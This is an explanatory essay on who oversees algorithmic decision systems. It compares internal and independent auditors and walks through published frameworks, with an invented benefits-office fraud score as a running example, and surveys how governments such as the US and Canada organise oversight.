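# Internal and independent human oversight of algorithmic systems

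## Who can oversee an algorithm, and what makes an overseer independent

Human oversight of algorithmic systems means that people monitor software that makes or advises on decisions, and have enough knowledge and power to correct, restrict or stop it. An algorithmic system includes the software, the staff who use its output and the procedures they follow. Governments use such systems to screen benefit claims and advise judges on bail. Companies use them to sort job applicants, and some sell general-purpose AI models that others build into their own systems. Some overseers work for the organisation that builds or runs the system. Others, such as regulators, state auditors, courts and academic researchers, work outside it.

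In an invented example, a city's benefits office handles 50,000 claims a year and uses fraud-scoring software bought from a private company. The software scores every claim and flags the 2,000 with the highest scores. Twenty caseworkers review about a hundred flagged claims each and decide whether to pay, ask for documents or stop payment. The city's own audit team reviews the software once a year. A state auditor, who answers to the state, not the city, can inspect both the caseworkers' decisions and the audit team's reviews.

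### Single decisions and whole systems

All of these people oversee the score, but they do different jobs. The caseworker is a frontline overseer, an employee who sees the algorithm's output on one case and may accept its recommendation or override it. A good caseworker notices that the "second address" on a flagged claim is a hospital, and pays the claim. That helps one claimant but doesn't change the program, which will flag the next long-term patient too.

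A caseworker can't detect other faults from the flagged files alone. Suppose that people who moved house in the past year make up a tenth of claimants but 800 of the 2,000 flags. The program then flags 16 percent of recent movers and under 3 percent of everyone else, a sixfold difference. About forty of a caseworker's hundred files belong to movers, each with some plausible oddity in the address record, and the caseworker never sees the 48,000 unflagged claims that would show how few claimants have moved. The audit team can work out both rates in an afternoon if it has the data. But the gap alone doesn't prove a fault, because movers might cheat more often. To find out, the team needs the results of the investigations, and preferably results from a random sample of unflagged claims investigated just as thoroughly.

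*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists tried to agree on what human oversight means. It makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, and systemic oversight, such as a designer noticing that a model's accuracy has slipped over many patients and retraining it. It adds compliance oversight, in which someone enforces the law or a contract. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of an AI tool is both its user and its overseer, and can report a worrying pattern to the people who can retrain the model.

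One working definition of human oversight is a deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system" for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Software may help them, and several people or organisations may share the work. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

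Oversight in this sense is "deliberate", so a caseworker who happens to spot errors is not yet an overseer; the office has to assign the job and train someone for it. To "intervene", an overseer needs both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do so. If the office blames caseworkers for wrong decisions but gives them no time or authority to go against the score, it has created what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they also found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

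This definition does not require an overseer to be independent. A caseworker employed by the city can meet it if they have good training and a light enough caseload.

### Kinds of audit

Independence usually comes up in connection with audits. An audit compares how a system performs with how it is supposed to perform, and the auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out three conventional types:

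- **First-party audit:** a company examines its own products. Many corporate AI ethics teams do this kind of work.
- **Second-party audit:** the auditee's contractual counterparty, often a customer, does the examining or hires someone to do it.
- **Third-party audit:** an ostensibly independent body does the examining, typically against standards that exist before the audit starts.

The city's audit team carries out a first-party audit when it reviews how the benefits office uses the score. If the same team tests the vendor's software under the purchase contract, it carries out a second-party audit, because it is now auditing the vendor. The state auditor's inspection is a third-party audit. A newspaper that finds three hundred wrongly stopped claims has not conducted an audit in the conventional sense, although Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profit groups with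 exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems.

Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal oversight, done by people with a direct employment or contractual relationship with the auditee, from external oversight, done by people with no such ties. The two sets of terms don't match. Suppose the benefits office, after some bad press, hires a consultant to check whether the score is fair. Many people would call that a third-party audit, but it is internal oversight because the consultant works under contract to the auditee.

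Raji and colleagues use the term "third-party audit" broadly. One of their examples is an assessment of the human rights impact of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, by a non-profit organisation that Facebook chose in 2018. Another is the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool before it goes on sale, where the maker has no say in who regulates it. They also compared thirteen audit schemes, mostly from outside AI, and classed ten as third-party. In six of those ten, including the audits of public companies' financial statements, the auditee selects and pays the auditor.

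They warn that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee picks and pays the auditor and decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, particularly if little has to happen afterwards. Their main illustration is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled public communication about the results. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring vendor, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask, an arrangement the auditors called a "cooperative audit".

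### Six questions about an overseer

It is safer to set the label aside and ask who holds power over the overseer. Independent oversight, in the strict sense, is oversight by people whom the overseen organisation does not select, pay, direct or silence. The point of wanting it is that such people have less to lose by reporting bad news. It is a matter of degree, and an overseer can have a good deal of one part of it and very little of another. In the invented city, the parts might look like this:

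| | Caseworker | City audit team | Hired consultant | State auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the overseer? | Benefits office | City manager | Benefits office | State voters |
| Who pays? | City | City | Benefits office | State legislature |
| Who sets the scope? | Benefits office, which assigns flagged claims only | City manager, on the team's advice | Benefits office, in the contract | State auditor |
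| Who grants access? | Benefits office: the claim file and the score | City manager for city data; the vendor for code | Benefits office, in the contract | State law |
| Who may publish? | Benefits office | City manager | Benefits office | State auditor |
| Who can punish the overseer? | Supervisor | City manager | Benefits office, by not hiring the consultant again | Voters and the legislature |

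The consultant's report is the only one of the four labeled "independent" on its cover, but the consultant is less independent than the city's own audit team, which at least answers to someone above the benefits office. This result depends on the contract in the example. If the city council chose the consultant and the contract guaranteed the fee and a right to publish, the consultant would be more independent.

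One party can pay an overseer while another selects it, as in American aviation. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration relied on representatives who certified that aircraft met safety standards. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote in Skift (2013) that the regulator selected and supervised these experts even when they worked for the manufacturer. From 2005, qualified manufacturers could choose which of their own employees would certify aircraft. Although the certifier's employer could be the same before and after the change, the former chairman saw a slide toward self-certification because the company, rather than the regulator, now chose the certifier. This is one critic's opinion, but the change did alter who held power over the certifier.

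Access, meaning what an overseer may see and test, can come from the auditee's consent or from the law. The benefits office can keep the consultant from seeing the vendor's code by leaving it out of the contract. A regulator may be able to require access. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) traces how the largest US federal regulators have gained authority since the Civil War to collect documents and enter private premises without suspicion of wrongdoing. Raji and colleagues found some route to confidential information in every audit scheme they compared, and they consider the lack of such access the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. They don't accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse it. For its face recognition tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has companies run their models through a custom software interface, so it can measure performance while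 the models stay protected.

Outside overseers can still be vulnerable to pressure from a company that neither chose nor pays them. Researchers at New York University studied how Facebook's algorithm delivers advertisements and received a cease-and-desist order. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Both groups had set their own questions, which is a large part of independence, but they had no legal right to the data and little protection against the company. A state auditor has, at least formally, both a legal right to data and protection against the company being audited.

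Independence also doesn't make an overseer competent. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Johann Laux distinguishes two ways in which human overseers fail, lack of competence and wrong incentives. Changing who pays and selects the overseer addresses the incentives. If the state auditor employs nobody who can compare flag rates between groups, the office may be fully independent and still miss that movers are flagged at a different rate. The benefits office's own analyst, who built the spreadsheet, might have found this in a week.

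### Before, during and after

The timing of oversight also matters. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in a 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms require independent oversight. *Algorithmic Accountability*, his slides for a 2017 talk, divides that oversight into three stages, each with a public model: planning oversight, as zoning boards do; continuous monitoring, as the Federal Reserve does for banks; and retrospective analysis after a disaster, as the National Transportation Safety Board does (Shneiderman, 2017).

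In an interview on Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared planning oversight to building a house, where a board reviews the plans before construction and an inspector later issues a certificate of occupancy. For the fraud score, an outside board would ask before the purchase what data the program reads and how often it would have been wrong about last year's claims. Changing the design costs least at that point, but the board can only guess how twenty busy caseworkers will treat the program's flags.

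In the invented city, a monitor who received monthly figures would see about 67 recent movers among 167 flags, where a tenth would be 17, and could start asking questions in the first month. However, Raji and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an auditor who stays with one organisation gains expertise about it but may also grow too friendly with it.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, recommends detailed audit trails, similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. Retrospective analysis also depends on someone noticing that a disaster has happened. This can be harder with an algorithm than with an airliner crash, because forty people across a city who each lose a benefit may never hear of one another.

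Shneiderman cites the NTSB more often than any other model, and its history is relevant to nearly every row of the table. It began inside the Department of Transportation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* recounts that the board's accident investigations could reveal failings in the department's own oversight, and that Congress concluded an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the board from the department. The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress funds the board directly, according to GeekWire, which also reported Shneiderman's suggestion that it could be a useful model for a federal AI watchdog.

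Shneiderman calls such a watchdog a National Algorithms Safety Board. The 2017 slides leave open how independent it would be and what powers it would have to subpoena evidence and enforce its recommendations. Shneiderman has wavered on whether to create the board. In a 2021 essay, he called it "an appealing notion" but thought it more realistic for existing agencies to improve their capacity to investigate serious failures in their own industries. *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (Shneiderman, 2023) reopened the question and added accounting firms and insurers as candidates. Clients choose and pay their accountants, so accounting firms would have the same problem as consultants. Existing agencies know their industries and already have legal powers. But an agency that approved a medical algorithm and later investigated its failure would be judging its own approval, which is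 the conflict that Congress removed from transport in 1974.

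## The case for inside and outside oversight

The same people often support both internal and external audits. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, for example, is the first author of a detailed case for internal audits and of *Outsider Oversight*, which warns against relying on internal audits alone. The two cases rest on separate premises, some of them much weaker than others.

### The argument for insiders

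Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that companies assign a dedicated team of employees to audit an AI product while other employees are still building it. All but one of the nine authors worked at Google. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Insiders see a design before it can hurt anyone.
2. They can look at everything, including training data, code and internal documents, and they can question the engineers.
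3. They know how the organisation builds and uses the product.
4. They can get the product changed, or dropped.

If all four hold, insiders can prevent harms that outsiders can only report afterwards.

Internal auditors have the advantage of seeing a system early, because outside audits usually start after launch. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that a late audit can delay repairs while the harm spreads. Raji and colleagues describe audits of two products from an imaginary company, a photo booth that detects smiles and a model that predicts child abuse. An auditor who notices that 78 percent of the faces in the smile detector's training photos are 45 or younger can ask for more varied photos before the company delivers a booth. The audit of the child abuse model might lead the company to cancel the project.

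Outsiders can also review a system early, if the law lets them. A state could require welfare software to be approved before sale, as the US already does for medical AI tools. But the approving agency usually sees a finished design, whereas an employee can object while the team is still choosing its data. Early review also involves guesswork. Designers picture an idealised system, as Raji and colleagues concede, and people then use the real one in ways nobody planned.

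Good recent evidence supports the premise about access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the recommendation software of the social network X, which has voluntarily published much of its code. The audit traced the posts a user sees back through about 615,000 lines of code to find what had selected and ranked them. It found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. The code also lowers the ranking of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, using a factor of 0.75 by default, but X can set a different value outside the published code. An outsider can therefore learn that the penalty exists but not how large it is, while an employee with access to the live settings could look up its size.

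Even this access was unusually generous. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code directly.

Insiders don't always have full access either. Records may be scattered across teams or missing, in which case the auditors may have to write them. Organisations that buy their software have even less access. The audit team in the invented city has every claim file, but it can't read the vendor's code unless the purchase contract allows it. So this premise holds for companies that build systems, but much less for the public bodies that buy them.

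Insiders can interview engineers and learn what a performance figure leaves out. If a team chose to miss some fraud rather than accuse honest people, it made a value judgment, and an accuracy score won't show who made it or why. But people who know the reasons for a decision also tend to find them reasonable. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and they want auditors to follow a fixed procedure that produces documents at every stage. This makes it harder to skip an awkward test, although the company still writes the principles it tests against.

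The claim that insiders can change the product is the weakest of the four. In the 2020 framework, the audit team presents its findings to managers and the product team, then drafts a repair plan with the engineers. Auditors can recommend dropping a product, but managers decide. Access to those managers helps a lot when the repair is easy, but less when it would mean missing a launch date.

The best reply to this objection is the design history file, an idea from the medical device industry. It collects the documents and decisions of a project in one place, so a warning that managers ignored stays on record for a regulator or court to find. But the file only helps if somebody outside the company has the right to read it.

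### The argument for outsiders

The case for outsiders also has four premises:

1. They lose nothing when the result is bad.
2. They are free to say what they found.
3. They pay attention to people who are not the company's customers.
4. The public has reason to believe them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries.

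Outsiders have a stake too. A consulting firm wants the next contract, and evidence from other industries shows that pay sways auditors. Academics need publishable results. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues warn that if only academics get access, audits may drift towards novel questions rather than those that matter to the people affected.

A professor, a newspaper and a regulator are each biased, but their biases differ and none of them profits from the product, whereas three employees of the same company have the same reason to overlook the same flaw. This supports having several kinds of outside reviewer, but only weakly supports hiring a single auditor.

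Companies that open their files to researchers usually want them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who refuses stays free to talk but sees very little. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises. The auditors would then publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full version to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

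American financial auditing uses another compromise. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit public companies and does not publish a deficiency if the audit firm fixes it within 12 months. The firm must therefore fix the problem to keep it confidential, whereas an ordinary non-disclosure agreement promises confidentiality whether or not the company fixes anything.

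A company that sells prediction software to police departments listens to the police because they pay for it. The people officers stop on the software's advice are not customers, so the company has less reason to listen to them. Raji and colleagues find that internal audits mostly track the concerns of regulators and customers, because those concerns create legal risk, and that they focus on problems that are easy to measure. For example, a hiring company may test whether its score treats men and women alike but never test whether it predicts good work.

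An insider could ask the people affected, but the company would still choose whom to ask and how to interpret the answers. Outsiders also have blind spots, particularly if they rely on complaints. For example, residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods report fewer street problems to American city hotlines, but early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator seem, if anything, to have come more often from minority neighbourhoods, so the bias can run in either direction.

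Even an honest company needs credible oversight, because a sound audit can't reassure people who don't believe it. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, outside stakeholders and the general public don't see internal audits as credible or independent. But a credible overseer can still miss problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran its face recognition tests for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Companies can also use a trusted organization's name to seem credible. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had collected its photos.

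### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Internal and independent oversight are easier to compare when both are held to the same test. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and sets out four conditions a person needs to do that reliably.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. The overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can destroy. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight.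 Someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

They had in mind people who supervise a running system, but they consider the definition broad enough to cover many other roles. They don't rate insiders against outsiders. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the arguments above.

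| | Company audit team | Outside researcher | Regulator with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Medium: recommends, but managers decide | Low: can publish and persuade | High where the law allows orders, but often late |
| Epistemic access | High for software the company built, lower for software it bought | Low: outputs, occasionally some code | Medium: can demand documents but may lack staff to interpret them |
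| Self-control | Depends on workload | Depends on workload | Depends on workload |
| Fitting intentions | Medium: shares the employer's interests | Fairly high, apart from the wish for a striking result | Fairly high, unless its own earlier approval is in question |

Adding up each column would be a mistake because all four conditions are necessary. Each comes in degrees, but a high score on one can't make up for a near-zero on another. A researcher with excellent intentions but no power doesn't reduce risk, and neither does an audit team that knows everything but doesn't want to delay the launch.

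An internal audit team's knowledge and an outside regulator's motives add up to good oversight only if the team shares its findings with the regulator. If the findings stay inside the company, the regulator is no better informed than before, and neither overseer has both the knowledge and the motives.

Overseers can also have the wrong intentions without being bad people. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair scores. If the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. A company can fix part of this without involving an outsider by giving the duties to different employees.

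The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Sterz and colleagues compared its provisions with their conditions for effective oversight and found plenty on power and knowledge but very little on intentions, where outsiders have their advantage. The Act also requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a caseworker who knows about automation bias may still follow a system's score when short of time.

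### A worked illustration

Two imperfect overseers can complement each other when one finds more flaws and the other gets a larger share of them fixed. Suppose a hypothetical system has 100 flaws. An insider finds 70 and gets half of those fixed, for a total of 35. An outsider with legal powers finds only 40 but gets 95 percent of those fixed, for a total of 38, slightly more than the insider.

Now suppose both examine the system and their findings are unrelated, so the outsider finds 40 percent of the flaws the insider found and 40 percent of the ones the insider missed. When both report a flaw, the insider's report gets it fixed half the time, and the outsider's report gets 95 percent of the remaining flaws fixed, so 97.5 percent of the flaws they both report are fixed.

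| Who finds the flaw | Flaws | Share fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28 | 97.5% | 27.3 |
| Insider only | 42 | 50% | 21.0 |
| Outsider only | 12 | 95% | 11.4 |
| Neither | 18 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 59.7 |

Together, the insider and outsider fix about 60 percent of the flaws. If the outsider finds only flaws that the insider also finds, they fix 54 percent: 39 of the 40 shared flaws and 15 of the other 30. So an outsider who discovers nothing new still adds 19 percentage points by getting more of the known flaws repaired.

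If better access raises the outsider's finding rate from 40 to 60 percent, and the insider's and outsider's findings are again unrelated, the total rises to 72 percent. Strengthening the insider has about the same effect. If managers fix 80 percent of what the insider reports instead of half, and the outsider's rate stays at 40 percent, the total reaches 73 percent. The choice between the two reforms then depends on which is cheaper or politically easier.

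In the model, a misspelled label and a wrongly stopped pension each count as one flaw. The model leaves out timing, although a flaw that an insider catches before launch hurts nobody and one that an outsider catches two years later may have hurt thousands. It also leaves out false alarms and the cost of both overseers.

Most importantly, it treats each overseer's effort as fixed. The insider might work harder because an outside audit is coming, or might relax because someone else will catch the mistakes. If both relax, so that the insider finds 40 flaws instead of 70 and the outsider finds 20 instead of 40, together they fix about 35, the same number the insider fixed when working alone.

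### Who oversees the overseers

Johann Laux argues for institutionalised distrust, an idea borrowed from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka observed that citizens can trust democratic institutions because those institutions are built on distrust. Elections, separate powers and independent courts are all designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux wants to design AI oversight on the same assumption.

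Laux separates overseers who help make a decision, like a caseworker, from those who can only correct it afterwards, like an auditor, and proposes six principles to keep both kinds competent and properly motivated. In the invented city, the benefits office would have to justify its oversight with evidence that caseworkers can catch the program's errors. Auditors would serve limited terms so that they don't grow dependent on the office. Groups would make some of the decisions, for the same reason that a court uses twelve jurors. No single oversight body would hold all the power. Claimants could appeal or sue when oversight fails them, and the city would publish how its overseers work and how well they perform.

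Laux expects the principles to help counter bad incentives but is less confident about competence. Limited terms reduce auditors' expertise, and groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them. Good performance can also be hard to define. People can agree that fewer injuries are better, but they often disagree about what makes a benefits decision fair, and when they do, nobody can say whether an overseer has succeeded.

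An obvious objection is that the chain never ends, since somebody must then oversee the overseers' overseers. Laux proposes several bodies of similar technical skill that check one another. Brundage and colleagues prefer a single "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the accounting oversight board. This non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The chain would then end with elected officials, who can also fail but whom voters can remove.

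### Green's case against relying on frontline overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) criticizes the most common arrangement, in which a government uses an algorithm and has an employee check each result. Green uses "human oversight" only for this arrangement, so the criticism applies to these employees and not to auditors or regulators.

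Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require that a human keep discretion over the decision, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

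Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button. Most of the experiments Green reviews suggest that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, in which case giving them discretion doesn't help much. None of the policies defines "meaningful", and the measures they suggest, such as explaining the algorithm's output to staff, have often failed to improve decisions. The underlying problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

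The second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it can't change any.

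The promise also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After a false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the technology vendors blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Some of Green's own evidence suggests that frontline overseers can be useful. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed and warn against giving up on human oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. These points are compatible with Green's conclusion, which depends mainly on the burden of proof. If overseers succeed in some offices and fail in others, an agency that relies on them should have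 to show that its own overseers succeed.

Green also argues that even perfect overseers would not be enough, since they would only make an unjust use of algorithms run more smoothly. This argument depends on the moral claim that some uses are wrong however accurate the algorithm is. Someone who thinks police face recognition would be fine if it worked has no reason to accept this part of the argument.

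Green proposes to replace blanket rules with a procedure in two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
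| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If an agency wants people to work with an algorithm, it must test the two together before adopting the combination. Green suggests starting with quick online experiments on ordinary people, then testing the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring them after it is adopted, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

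In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the agency may use the algorithm. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The department publishes a report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure US agencies already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they addressed the comments in the final version.

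### Cost, delay and political capacity

Testing takes staff time. If each of the twenty caseworkers in the invented city decided fifty old claims, half with the fraud score and half without, the test would require 1,000 reviews, half the number of flagged claims they review in a normal year. Green limits the procedure to high-stakes uses, and online experiments take less staff time. Cities could also share results, but these would only partly apply elsewhere because staff in different offices respond to algorithms differently.

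Delaying an algorithm's use can also harm people. Green accepts that algorithms can sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than officials. If the fraud score does so, every month of review leaves claimants with worse decisions than they could have had, but if the score is faulty, the delay protects them. The office can't know which is true until it has tested the score, so the case for waiting is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo, such as when a family loses its rent money.

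Software also changes after the council approves it. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Green asks for continued monitoring but gives no rule for when an update needs new approval. Reviewing every update would take nearly all of the council's time, but without any further reviews the vendor could replace the program that the council approved.

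The political objection is the most serious. Council members would have to judge statistical studies, and even national regulators are short of people who can. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress, called for 75 new positions at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, partly because of this shortage. Green concedes that robust public participation "remains an open challenge". People on benefits are a minority in most cities and may not have a free evening for a council meeting, so the majority could easily approve a tool that burdens only that minority.

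A vote at least settles who is responsible. Once the council has approved the score, its members can't put all the blame on a caseworker. But public approval would also give a bad algorithm more legitimacy than a caseworker's signature could, so Green's own second objection also applies to the proposal. The risk is greatest when the council has only the agency's report. That report is a first-party audit by an office that wants to use the software, and Green's procedure doesn't require an independent expert to check it before the vote.

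## How governments and companies organise oversight

Most governments rely on officials inside each agency to oversee its software, and on courts, auditors and ombudsmen that were checking the government's work long before it used such software. Green proposes putting algorithms to a public vote, but few governments do this. Companies have adapted an arrangement that large firms already used for financial risk.

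The main forms in government look like this:

| Form | Powers | Answers to | Who pays | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline official | Overrides the algorithm in one case | Supervisor | Agency | Sees only single cases |
| Chief AI officer | Sets rules for the agency's AI and can waive some | Agency head | Agency | Must also promote AI |
| Agency AI board | Coordinates AI policy | Agency head | Agency | Members want their own programmes to succeed |
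| National audit office | Examines any programme, recommends changes | Legislature | State budget | Usually can't order anything |
| Data protection authority | Demands documents, bans uses of data, fines | The law and the courts | State budget | Covers personal data only |
| Ombudsman | Investigates complaints, recommends remedies | Legislature | State budget | Agencies can refuse |
| Court | Cancels unlawful decisions | Higher courts | State budget | Waits for someone to sue |
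| Local civilian review body | Advises the city council | City council | City, though members are often volunteers | Council can ignore it |

### Officials inside the agency

Frontline officials usually have the power to override an algorithm, but using it can be risky for them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, points out that officials may fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. A caseworker who follows a bad score can blame the score, but has no such excuse after overriding a good one. An office could reduce this fear by reviewing accepted scores as closely as it reviews overrides.

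In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool's advice. When staff rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat it as if it were making the decisions itself. The city's benefits office could then no longer answer criticism of its fraud score by saying that a caseworker makes the decision.

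Each US federal agency also has a senior official responsible for all its AI systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires every agency to name a chief AI officer. The largest agencies must also convene an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that sets out what the system is for, whom it could harm and how the agency will limit the harm. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal.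 Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

The chief AI officer can waive any of the requirements for a particular system in a written decision that goes to the budget office. This power matters more because the White House also wants chief AI officers to advocate for AI and speed up its adoption, which gives them the same kind of conflict as Sterz and colleagues' personnel manager. Refusing a waiver protects the public but slows down a project the officer is supposed to help.

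The memorandum also requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use. This helps auditors, who can't examine a system they don't know about. But each agency compiles its own inventory, and it may leave out an old scoring formula in a spreadsheet because the people who use it don't think of it as AI.

A 2023 Connecticut law requires the Department of Administrative Services, which serves the other state agencies, to oversee their AI systems. Every year the department lists the systems and records whether each one makes decisions by itself or only informs them, and whether anyone assessed its impact before it went into use. The department also keeps checking the systems for unlawful discrimination. It has no stake in any one welfare or policing programme, though it answers to the same governor as the agencies it checks.

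Other states have since set up central bodies. A 2025 Kentucky law created an AI governance committee in the state's technology office. Texas passed a law the same year under which its Department of Information Resources sets minimum standards for government systems that need "heightened scrutiny". Central offices like these can afford to hire a statistician when a small agency can't. Their oversight is internal to the state as a whole, but closer to independent for any single agency.

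### Canada's peer reviewers

Canada's federal government has outside experts review some automated systems before it uses them. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire about what a system will decide and whom it could harm. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from level one, for decisions with small, easily reversed effects, to level four, for decisions with very serious effects that may be permanent. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision, and a level four system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

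Peer review is required from level two upwards. The department must consult at least one qualified expert, or at least two if the system is at level four. It can instead describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal. The experts may come from another public body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a private contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use.

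The duty to publish is the most valuable part of the Canadian requirement. A department can't keep a review completely secret, whereas the hired consultant in the invented city needed the benefits office's permission to say anything. But the department still picks the reviewer, may publish a summary instead of the full text, and doesn't have to follow the advice. Like any early review, the Canadian review also takes place before anyone has seen staff use the system.

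### Outside the agency

The OECD's *Public Integrity Handbook*, a guide for governments from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, says that an agency's internal controls can eliminate most irregularities and produce records that outsiders can use. But these controls may lack the independence needed to investigate wrongdoing, so the OECD wants every public body to have both internal and independent oversight.

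Accountability can be divided into answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's actions, and enforcement, formal action against bad conduct. Outside oversight bodies differ mainly in how much enforcement power they have. National audit offices, which the OECD calls supreme audit institutions, report to the legislature on whether programmes are lawful and work well. Some can hold officials financially liable, but most can only recommend changes.

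A recommendation has more effect when somebody follows up on it. After an audit by Australia's national audit office, the Department of Agriculture made a named senior official responsible for each recommendation and had the deputy secretary approve progress reports. In Ontario, Canada, the ombudsman's team for systemic investigations sets deadlines for public bodies to report on what they have done. It checks their answers with advocacy groups and can open a second investigation if it is dissatisfied.

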